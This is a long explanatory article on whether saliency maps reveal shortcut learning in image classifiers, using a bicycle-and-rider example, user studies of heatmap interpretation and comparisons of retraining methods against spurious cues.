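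Clark and colleagues suggest that earlier successes, including the horse tag, need to be re-examined because the cues in them were also conspicuous. For the tag, though, the evidence that the classifier relied on it comes mainly from the edited photographs, not the map.

### Better maps without better classifiers

If saliency maps showed what a classifier relies on, moving their bright regions onto the right part of the picture should go with better results on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected this, but report in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that it did not. They trained networks to find enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other, so a network that had learned to recognise the source would do badly. In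 a similar task with pneumonia, the misleading cue was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

They compared ordinary training with several methods that use an outline of the relevant area. Three of these are in the table:

- Masked training scrambles the pixels outside the outline.
- ActDiff penalises the network if its internal numbers differ between the scrambled picture and the original.
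- GradMask penalises large gradients outside the outline, so it acts directly on the map.

"Overlap" is the area shared by the outline and the brightest part of the input-gradient map, divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
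| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUC, although its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. The ordinary network's AUC was even lower, at 0.20, which means that it was systematically wrong. GradMask seems to have stopped the network from relying on the direction of the X-ray without teaching it to recognise pneumonia. When the source of the X-rays was not a cue, GradMask improved the heart maps from 0.48 to 0.55 but raised the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

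The saliency maps did match how well networks generalised in an artificial task, where the networks had to count crosses and a small box in one corner revealed the answer. The exception was networks trained with masking, which generalised well although their maps were still bright on the box.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter learned inside the outline can also respond to similar patterns outside it. Similarly, a network trained only on bicycles without riders might have filters for frame tubes that also respond to the straight edges of a shin. Its saliency map could then be bright on a rider's legs even though it never learned to associate riders with bicycles.

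The experiments used small medical collections and extreme shifts, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. The experiments also cannot show whether the maps misrepresented what the networks used or the networks used misleading cues inside the outline. Either would make a map a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on new data.

### Shortcuts without a location

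Some shortcuts have no particular location in the picture, so a bright patch on a saliency map could not mark them. *Invisible Shortcuts* studies traces that a camera or image file leaves throughout a photograph, such as those of JPEG compression. The researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet label and varied the share of each label's training pictures that had its setting. The networks' answers depended more on compression when the link between setting and label was more reliable. With strong links, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures that had the same links as the training set.

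Weaker links of this kind occur naturally. In a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers chose three sets of 6.4 million pictures from this collection, with weaker, typical and stronger links between subject and camera settings. Networks trained on the set with the strongest links were most easily misled by which camera took a picture.

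Photographs of cycle races may also be taken with different cameras and lenses than photographs of parked bicycles. If a classifier used that difference, covering one part of a picture would have little effect on its output, because the rest would still contain traces of the camera and lens. The saliency map could still be bright on legs or wheels for other reasons, and it would not show that the classifier was relying on the camera.

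Framing is another example. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, found that in a collection of lemon photographs, close-ups tended to show bad lemons and more distant shots good ones. They trained a network to compress each picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They then looked for numbers that differed between labels and varied these one at a time to see how the rebuilt picture changed. In the lemon pictures, one of these numbers controlled the zoom. The method finds correlations between image features and labels, so a separate test is needed to show whether a classifier uses them.

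Heatmaps gave a partial clue for the lemons, since they were bright on the background in images of good ones. For a collection of faces in which gender was a spurious cue, they were bright on hair, foreheads and eyes, which looks reasonable and does not reveal the problem. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* has a similar example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs by their colour. Its maps are bright on the animal's face and body. The maps correctly locate the colour, but a viewer would probably assume that the classifier was using the animal's features.

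### When bright or dark legs mislead

A bright patch on a cyclist's legs is a false alarm if the "bicycle" score doesn't depend on them. Removing the legs while keeping the same parts of the bicycle visible should then barely lower that score, and adding legs to pictures without a bicycle should barely raise it. The spurious score can measure part of this. If a tester adds a rider's legs to 200 pictures that the network does not label "bicycle", and 10 of them change to "bicycle", the spurious score is 0.05, low enough for a normal network by Adebayo and colleagues' standard. Legs alone would then be unlikely to produce the label, but they could still change it to "bicycle" when a bicycle is half hidden.

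Bare legs against a dark road are especially likely to cause false alarms, because they are pale and have long, clean edges. A useful control is to make the same map for a network trained on pictures in which legs in a riding position are equally common with and without bicycles. If the legs are just as bright in that map, the bright legs in the original map are not evidence of a shortcut. Using an edge detector as the control takes less work, but legs that an edge detector highlights may also matter to the network.

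Dark legs are false reassurance if the network depends on the rider anyway. This can happen in several ways:

- The rider is wearing black leggings. If black has the value 0, methods that multiply by the pixel value give the leggings almost no importance.
- The frame is enough for a high score in this picture, so a small change to the legs has no effect, as in the invented classifier with a capped score.
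- The network uses something else that goes with riders, such as a helmet or the long lens of a race photographer.
- The bicycle is parked. The network may fail to recognise it because there are no legs, but the map has no legs to mark.

Google PAIR's experiment with cats and dogs shows what saliency maps might look like for a parked bicycle with no rider. When half of the cats in the training pictures had a watermark, the network mistook many unmarked cats for dogs. Very few of the maps for these mistakes were bright in the corner where the watermark would have been. Google PAIR notes that poor training, rather than the missing watermark, may have caused some of the mistakes, and the maps were not enough to tell the two causes apart.

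## What people conclude from a heatmap, and whether using context rules out understanding

Even an accurate saliency map needs interpretation. A developer who sees a "bicycle" map that is brightest on the rider's legs will draw a conclusion about that photograph, then probably about the classifier as a whole, and perhaps about whether it understands what a bicycle is. Experiments have tested how well people draw the first two conclusions. The third depends partly on what "understand" means.

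### Huskies, wolves and snow

For the best-known of these experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions.

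| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without maps, and asking people the same questions twice can suggest to them that their first answers were wrong. The experiment also included only a bad classifier, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have appeared to judge it well.

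Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a more careful version as part of a series of experiments with 1,150 people. Three times, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. While studying, some saw saliency maps for the classifier, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests. The classifier was wrong about half of the husky and wolf photographs, so recognising the animals did not help.

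Two more experiments used leaves from two plant families, which most people can't tell apart, and photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer, averaged over the three rounds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Maps shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
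| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the huskies and wolves, where the cue was separate from the animal and easy to name. None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where to look but not which feature to look for there. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the classifier could be using how pointed the ear is or how broad its base is. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike, but they tested only three pairs of categories, so this evidence is weak. Standard automatic measures of how faithfully a map reflects the model did not predict which maps would help people.

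A cyclist's legs are as easy to name as snow, so a reader could confidently conclude that the classifier used them even when it was using the frame tubes behind them.

### Naming a feature and predicting the answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that people who saw saliency maps were much more likely to mention features such as legs, but only slightly better at predicting what the network would do. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. To help them, they had 12 similar photographs with the network's results, six correct detections and six errors. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples.

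Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference of less than one photograph in 14 that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). People overestimated the network whether or not they saw maps. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right about only six of the 14 photographs (42.9%).

Participants also listed features that they thought the network was sensitive to, and the maps had a much larger effect on these lists. Features with a definite place on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, made up 83.9% of those listed by people with maps and 54.6% of those listed by people without. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and colour and background less often.

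These were the horse's own legs, so they were core features. The result is still relevant to the cyclist example, because the researchers counted which features people named, not whether the network depended on them. Someone shown a map that is bright on a cyclist's legs will probably name the legs, whether or not the classifier depends on them. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that maps may lead people to overlook properties, such as contrast, that have no particular location.

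A recent experiment shows that a heatmap can tell people little even when it marks exactly the right place. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines instead of photographs, so that knowing what objects look like could not help. A simulated AI assigned each line to class A if a certain stretch contained a peak and to class B if it contained a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, though the researchers shifted it by different amounts for different groups. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new lines, also with heatmaps, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

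| Overlap of heatmap and true stretch | Answers predicted correctly | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with a perfect heatmap, many people stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give, and only about a quarter named the right pattern. Some predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose heatmaps were less accurate, nobody predicted more than three-quarters of the answers correctly. The comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive.

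Photographs might be easier to interpret because a reader can guess what matters about a wheel, but they might also be harder in one respect, because a plausible guess can be wrong and the reader usually gets no feedback to correct it.

### Believing wrong answers

People also tend to believe a classifier's answer when it comes with a map. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of heatmaps and other visual explanations, with 50 people in each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a map for the classifier's answer, but not the label's name, and judged whether the answer was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

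In a second task, participants saw maps for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 51.2% of the time when the classifier's own answer was right but only 30.0% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Participants still valued the explanations. On average across the studies, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

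The studies had no comparison group without maps, so they do not show how much of this belief the maps caused. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which tends to give unreliable answers. That paper mainly covers classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so its objections apply less strongly to heatmaps.

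The wider literature is just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people with and without maps. Of those 47, 26 found some benefit, 14 found some harm and 33 found no effect on at least one measure; the counts overlap because many studies reported more than one outcome. The evidence for a benefit was most consistent when people were looking for a bias or a bug, which fits the husky results.

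Studies still commonly ask people how well they understand a map, though this is a poor substitute for testing them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the classifier's decision and whether they trusted the classification. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the heatmap was fully correct, and a reader of a real map usually can't tell whether it is.

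### Two opposite mistakes

Someone who sees a map that is bright on the bicycle may take it as proof that the classifier knows what a bicycle is. Müller cites evidence that people infer a model is correct when its map highlights informative parts of the picture. But Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between people's confidence in an answer and how closely the map matched the object. So the position of the bright region may explain only some of this trust, and being given any explanation at all may account for more of it.

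A heatmap is weak evidence of how a classifier recognises a bicycle. If the map is bright on the front wheel, the classifier could be responding to the circle, the spokes, the tyre tread or the shine of the rim. A classifier that relied on spokes might label a cartwheel "bicycle", yet its maps of ordinary bicycles would look reasonable. In Mucsányi and colleagues' terms, a map gives only part of the answer to the "how" question.

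The opposite mistake is to see a map that is bright on the legs and conclude that the classifier has learned nothing about bicycles. In a similar example from *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) gave a blurred photograph of a man and a fish to a network trained on blurred pictures. The network still classified it as "fish" with 94% confidence, but the Grad-CAM map had shifted from the fish to the man and the background. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a map can make a correct answer look wrong.

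The map might still be accurate, since the network could have started relying on the man when the fish became hard to see. A reader would then be wrong to reject the answer, even with good reason to suspect the cue. Relying on the man in the blurred photograph would not show that the network needed him in the sharp one.

Experts can also generalise too quickly. Müller describes interviews in which AI developers found an apparent problem in a few maps and stopped looking for other problems, without checking whether the first affected the whole dataset. Someone who sees the rider's legs highlighted in three heatmaps could easily do the same and never test the classifier on a photograph of a parked bicycle.

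### From a shortcut to a lack of understanding

The argument that a classifier does not understand what a bicycle is because it uses the rider's legs has three premises:

1. The classifier relies on the rider's legs to recognise bicycles.
2. A classifier that relies on the legs fails when there is a bicycle but no rider.
3. Anything that understood what a bicycle is would not fail in that situation.

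The argument is appealing because the classifier's correct answers concealed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues tell an unpublished story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paints, and when the researchers controlled for smell, they could no longer do it. Choosing the right path, however often, did not show that the rats had good colour vision.

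Geirhos and colleagues call the underlying error the "same strategy assumption", the belief that anything that performs like a person must work like one. They adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 work on interpreting animal behaviour. In their version, researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its results. The rule concerns what counts as evidence for an ability, so a network that uses a shortcut may still have the ability. They explicitly allow that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

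A saliency map alone is not enough to establish the first premise, since the planted-cue tests showed that maps can highlight a cue that the network has not learned to rely on. Editing the photograph is a better way to establish it.

The second premise is ambiguous because "relies on" can mean "uses" or "needs". Suppose removing the legs lowers a classifier's "bicycle" score, but "bicycle" still scores highest. That classifier uses the legs but doesn't need them, so the second premise is true only of classifiers that need the legs. But if "relies on" means "needs", a drop in the score isn't enough to establish the first premise, and the tester has to show that removing the legs changes the classifier's answer.

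The third premise is too strong. A person who fails to notice a bicycle against some railings at dusk still knows what a bicycle is, and a classifier might likewise miss a parked bicycle because its thin tubes are hard to see. The premise is more plausible if it is limited to the claim that anything that understood what a bicycle is would usually recognise one in plain view.

With these corrections, the argument applies only to a classifier that often fails to recognise riderless bicycles in plain view. Some older classifiers came close to failing this way with other objects, such as the VGG-19 that ranked most photographs with a computer mouse in the wrong order.

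### Context as evidence

The main objection to the argument is that people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object when it appears in its expected surroundings. A rider is also real evidence for a bicycle, so it would be odd to ignore one. In the invented collection of 2,000 photographs, seeing riding legs multiplies the odds of a bicycle by 16. Riding legs are absent from 20% of the bicycle photographs and 95% of the others, so seeing none multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

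The table shows how confident an ideal observer would be after combining the evidence from the legs with the view of the bicycle. The odds in the second column are also invented, and the calculation assumes the two kinds of evidence are independent.

| View | Odds of a bicycle, ignoring legs | Probability with riding legs | Probability without riding legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle in plain view | 10,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | 99.95% |
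| Something half hidden in poor light | 2 to 1 | 97% | 30% |
| Clearly no bicycle | 1 to 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.002% |

When the view is poor, the rider's legs should affect the classifier's answer, and they do. If no rider is visible, even an ideal observer would judge that a half-hidden object is probably not a bicycle, and would sometimes be wrong. Missing a bicycle in this way is therefore not good evidence that a classifier lacks the concept. But when the view is clear, the legs should make almost no difference, whether or not there is a bicycle. If removing the rider changes the answer then, the classifier has probably learned too little about the bicycle itself.

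The usual reply to the objection is that people can generally still recognise an object when its context is missing or misleading. Geirhos and colleagues summarise the psychological research as showing that missing context affects people's answers much less than networks' answers. The results from MissingBench-Verified are consistent with this, although they concern parts rather than whole objects. When a bicycle's handlebar was missing, the rest of the bicycle and the scene both suggested that it would be there, yet people noticed such missing parts far more often than any of the vision-language models did.

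The reply is partly convincing. People use context and still know what a bicycle is, so the two are compatible. This does not show that a particular classifier knows what a bicycle is, because it might have little besides context to go on. But people and networks both use context, to different degrees, and there is no obvious point at which using it starts to rule out understanding. People have also seen bicycles from every side, watched them move and often ridden them, whereas an image classifier has been trained only on labelled photographs, which may explain some of its greater dependence on context.

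### Behaviour that would count

High accuracy and a map on the right object are not enough to show that a model has the concept of a bicycle. No single further test would settle the question either, because having a concept involves several abilities that can come apart. The people who predicted the simulated AI's answers but described the wrong pattern had one ability without the other. For an image classifier, the following behaviour would be good evidence, especially in combination:

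- It recognises bicycles in plain view about as well without riders as with them, including in odd places such as a garage ceiling or the bottom of a drained canal.
- It does not label a person in a pedal boat "bicycle".
- The rider matters less to its score as the bicycle becomes easier to see.
- It gives a much lower score to a heap of wheels and tubes than to the same parts properly assembled.
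- It recognises bicycles unlike those in its training photographs, such as a penny-farthing or a child's drawing.

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test of this kind. The test images should differ clearly from the training data, there should be a well-defined right answer, and most current models should struggle. A photograph of a frame without wheels would fail the second condition, because people might disagree about whether it shows a bicycle. The third condition helps researchers choose informative tests, but it doesn't help them determine whether a particular model has the concept. Every model might pass a test because they have all learned what a bicycle is.

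The test could also be easy because a shortcut is enough to pass it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend trying a simple baseline that does not use the intended features. For the heap of parts, BagNet would be a suitable baseline, since it ignores how image patches fit together. If BagNet also scored the heap much lower than the assembled bicycle, the pictures would differ in some way other than how the parts are arranged, such as the number of visible spokes, and the test would need correcting.

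An image classifier's labels can show at most that it sorts pictures much as people do. Most people also know that a bicycle is for riding and that its pedals drive a wheel. Vision-language models can answer questions about such facts, but they may have learned the answers from text without connecting them to what is in the picture. A tester could check the connection by showing a model two photographs of the same bicycle, one with the chain on and one with it hanging loose, and asking whether pedalling would move the bicycle. Because the question is the same both times, the model would have to use the picture to answer both correctly. If it consistently got many such pairs right, with different parts and bicycles, that would be much stronger evidence that it has the concept of a bicycle than a correct label.

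## What changes when models are retrained to ignore the cue

Retraining can show whether a network could have learned to recognise bicycles without relying on the rider. Suppose developers train a new network on the same photographs but change the training so that relying on riders no longer helps. If the new network recognises parked bicycles, the photographs contained enough information about wheels and frames, and ordinary training had not required the original network to use it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the method may be poor or the photographs too few.

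### Skateboards without skateboarders

The closest experiment to the cyclist example is about skateboards and the people riding them. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used COCO-Stuff, which adds labels for surroundings such as road and ceiling to COCO's 80 kinds of object. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 to list everything in a photograph, then measured how much its detection of an object b depended on a companion z:

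bias(b, z) = average probability of b when z is present / average probability of b when z is absent

Both averages cover only photographs that contain b. For each object, the researchers chose the companion with the highest ratio among those present in at least 20% of the object's photographs, then kept the 20 most biased pairs. For skateboards, the companion was a person, with a ratio of 7.36. According to Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, who repeated the study, the training set had 2,473 photographs of a skateboard with a person and only 38 of a skateboard without one.

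The ratio is unstable when so few photographs lack the companion. For baseball gloves, it was 339 in the original study and 31 in the repeat study. The repeat study measured 3.41 for skateboards.

Bicycle and person are not among the 20 pairs in the appendix to *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, and bicycles are also missing from the list that Kim and colleagues compiled with their own network. The lowest ratio on the original list is 1.76, for cups and dining tables, so the ratio for bicycles and people was presumably no higher. The network could still have depended considerably on people to recognise bicycles. For example, a network that gave bicycles an average probability of 88% with a person and 50% without one would have a ratio of 1.76.

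### Pulling the two maps apart

Singh and colleagues tried two remedies. One uses class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the network's last grids by the final layer's own weights for a label. For every training photograph with both a skateboard and a person, they added a term to the loss:

overlap = Σ (skateboard map × person map)

The sum runs over the cells of the grid. In an invented example, a picture has two cells, one showing the person and the other the board. If the skateboard map has values of 0.6 and 0.4 in those cells and the person map has 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. If the skateboard map shifts to 0.1 and 0.9, the overlap falls to 0.18.

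A network could also reduce the overlap by moving the maps to irrelevant parts of the picture. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the maps of the ordinary network:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × overlap + 0.01 × drift

The two added terms partly conflict, because the ordinary network's skateboard map may already be bright on the person. Kim and colleagues found that the maps drifted far from the objects with these settings, so they had to make the drift penalty ten times as strong.

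Singh and colleagues warn that this remedy may fail when one thing covers the other, as with a person and a shirt. A cyclist's legs cover the bicycle frame in the same way.

### Splitting the features

The other remedy places no constraint on where the maps are bright. Singh and colleagues divided the 2,048 units before the network's final scores at random into two halves, xₒ and xₛ, each with its own weights:

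score = Wₒ·xₒ + Wₛ·xₛ

Training then depends on the photograph:

1. If a skateboard appears with a person, the network trains as usual on both halves.
2. If a skateboard appears alone, the program replaces xₛ with its recent average and leaves Wₛ unchanged. The network can then reduce its loss only by improving xₒ and Wₒ.
3. Photographs of a skateboard alone count for more. Their weight is the square root of the ratio between the two kinds of photograph, which for skateboards is √(2,473/38), or about 8.

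On test photographs, the network uses both halves throughout. The table shows average precision in percent, with and without the usual companion.

| Object | Alone, ordinary | Alone, maps separated | Alone, features split | With companion, ordinary | With companion, maps separated | With companion, features split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboard | 14.8 | 22.6 | 34.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
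| Skis | 2.8 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Snowboard | 2.1 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Tennis racket | 53.5 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Cup | 33.0 | 35.4 | 27.4 | 68.1 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 66.0 |

Splitting the features more than doubled the precision for skateboards pictured without people, with almost no loss for skateboards pictured with them. The training photographs were the same, so they already contained information about skateboards that ordinary training had not used.

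However, the gap between 14.8 and 91.3 exaggerates how much the ordinary network depended on people, because average precision also falls when there are fewer objects to find. The test set had 1,068 skateboards with people and 24 without. If a network ranked 24 false alarms alongside all the real skateboards, its precision would be 98% for skateboards with people and 50% for those without, even though it recognised both equally well. Comparisons between training methods don't have this problem, because they use the same test photographs.

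Nearly all of the average gain also comes from five objects (skis, skateboards, baseball gloves, sports balls and tennis rackets), and the test set had only 107 photographs of these without a person. For seven of the 20 objects, including cups, splitting the features made recognition without the companion worse, sometimes only slightly.

Kim and colleagues reimplemented the methods in their own code and found similar averages on COCO-Stuff, with 23.9% for ordinary training, 26.9% for separated maps and 28.1% for split features. Splitting the features without the extra weight gave 23.6%, and the extra weight without the split gave 24.0%, so the improvement needed both. They could not reproduce the original gain on a collection of animal attributes. Of the 24 skateboards without a person, the split network recognised one that the ordinary network had missed, and both missed 11. Much of the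 improvement for skateboards may therefore be in how the network ranks photographs, with few new detections.

### Penalising explanations outside the object

Developers can also mark the object in each training photograph and penalise the network for being sensitive to anything else. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name Right for the Right Reasons, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Singla and colleagues use a version based on the input gradient:

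penalty = Σ ((1 − c) × ∂loss/∂x)²

The sum runs over the pixels x, and the mask c is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so only gradients outside the object contribute. GradMask works on the same principle. It improved the saliency maps of X-ray networks but did not teach them to recognise pneumonia.

A network can incur a low penalty and still rely on the cue. The invented classifier with a capped score would incur no penalty for the rider's legs when the frame was visible, even though legs alone would be enough for it to label an image "bicycle".

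Singla and colleagues combined the penalty with a more direct method, core risk minimisation, which trains the network to give the right label when noise covers everything but the object. It minimises the average of

loss(f(x + z × (1 − c)), label)

where f is the network, x the photograph and z random noise. If nobody has marked the object, c is set to 1 everywhere, no noise is added, and the method becomes ordinary training.

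The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on about a million photographs with masks from Salient ImageNet. Adding noise to every training batch made the networks perform worse on clean photographs, so the researchers left it out of a random half of the batches. The figures are averages over four runs.

| Training | Clean photographs | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
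| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Using both methods raised accuracy on pictures with noisy surroundings by about 12 points and did not lower it on clean photographs. The networks did slightly worse when the noise was on the object, so the gain did not come simply from handling noise better. But they had trained on pictures with noisy surroundings, so the test does not show how well they would classify pictures with a clear but misleading rider. The masks are also too coarse to separate a cyclist's legs from the bicycle's frame.

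### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, needs no outlines. Developers sort the training photographs into groups by label and cue, which gives four groups for bicycles and riding legs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs, while GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise max over groups g of (average loss in g)

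The table applies this to the invented collection of 2,000 photographs, with invented losses for two classifiers.

| Group | Photographs | Loss, relies on legs | Loss, relies on the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, riding legs | 800 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Bicycle, no riding legs | 200 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Something else, riding legs | 50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Something else, no riding legs | 950 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
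| Average over photographs | | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Worst group | | 1.50 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training favours a classifier that relies on the rider's legs, because parked bicycles are too rare to affect the average loss much. GroupDRO gives each group a weight, with larger weights for groups that had high losses in earlier steps, so it favours a classifier that relies on the bicycle.

GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises the training images in the small groups. The training loss is then low for every group, but the network still misses new parked bicycles. Delzer and Bender note that the method's developers therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and stopped training early.

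### Retraining only the last layer

The method that reveals most about the original network leaves nearly all of it unchanged. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) calls it deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the photographs.
2. Keep every layer except the last one fixed. These layers turn a photograph into a list of features.
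3. Collect a much smaller set of photographs in which all groups are equally common. For bicycles, a quarter would show a bicycle with a rider, a quarter a bicycle alone, and so on.
4. Train a new last layer on the features of these photographs.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the new layer as a logistic regression, so it can only give the existing features new weights. In the balanced set, riders appear as often without a bicycle as with one, so a feature that detects them is of little use and its weight should shrink.

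If the repaired network then recognises parked bicycles, the original network must already have computed features that distinguish them from other things, but given those features too little weight. The 2022 paper reports that ordinary training does produce features for both the object and its background. This is strong evidence that a network can rely on a cue and still have learned other features. Those features may not be wheels and frames, though, because the new layer could rely on bicycle racks if the balanced set had many of them.

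When retraining only the last layer fails, the result is weaker evidence about what the network learned than a success would be. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can discard important information before its last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several standard benchmarks.

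### Five methods under difficult conditions

In a study published in April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these last two methods with three from research on explanations. They deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and the smallest groups had eight for training and two for validation. The cues included the brightness of a background, the opacity of a watermark and the hospital that a tissue sample came from. A somewhat larger medical dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural cue, the follicle's size.

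The three explanation-based methods work as follows:

- **P-ClArC** compares the network's internal numbers for pictures with and without the cue, within one label. The average difference gives a direction that represents the cue, and the program removes that direction from every picture's numbers.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same kind of direction but retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it. This is an explanation penalty that needs no outline.
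- **CFKD** alters each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the object itself has changed. If only the cue has changed, the picture joins the training set with its original label.

The table averages the results over all nine versions of the datasets. "Group average" is the mean accuracy of the four groups.

| Method | Needs labels for the cue | Group average | Worst group |
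|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | No | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD held up best, with the highest group average on six of the nine, though it did not help on one version of the tissue data. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

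Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining under unusually bad conditions. To keep the comparison equal, they reused training pictures for the balanced set, although the method's developers recommend holding some back. For most datasets this left 32 pictures, which the network usually classified correctly already, so it had almost no error to learn from. With 93 pictures per group in the follicle collection, the method raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, the second-best result there.

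Retraining can fail even when the network could learn the right cue. In one set of artificial images, a network had to judge the brightness of a small square but relied on the background instead. Retraining its last layer on those images raised average group accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.1%, while CFKD raised it to 94.5%.

Every method except CFKD needs to know which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, the technique that had exposed the horse tag. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and fully automatic sorting almost never worked, so a person had to pick out the groups by eye. On those five, replacing the true labels with SpRAy's lowered the average result by 1 to 4 points, depending on the method. In the worst case, only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy put in a small group belonged there.

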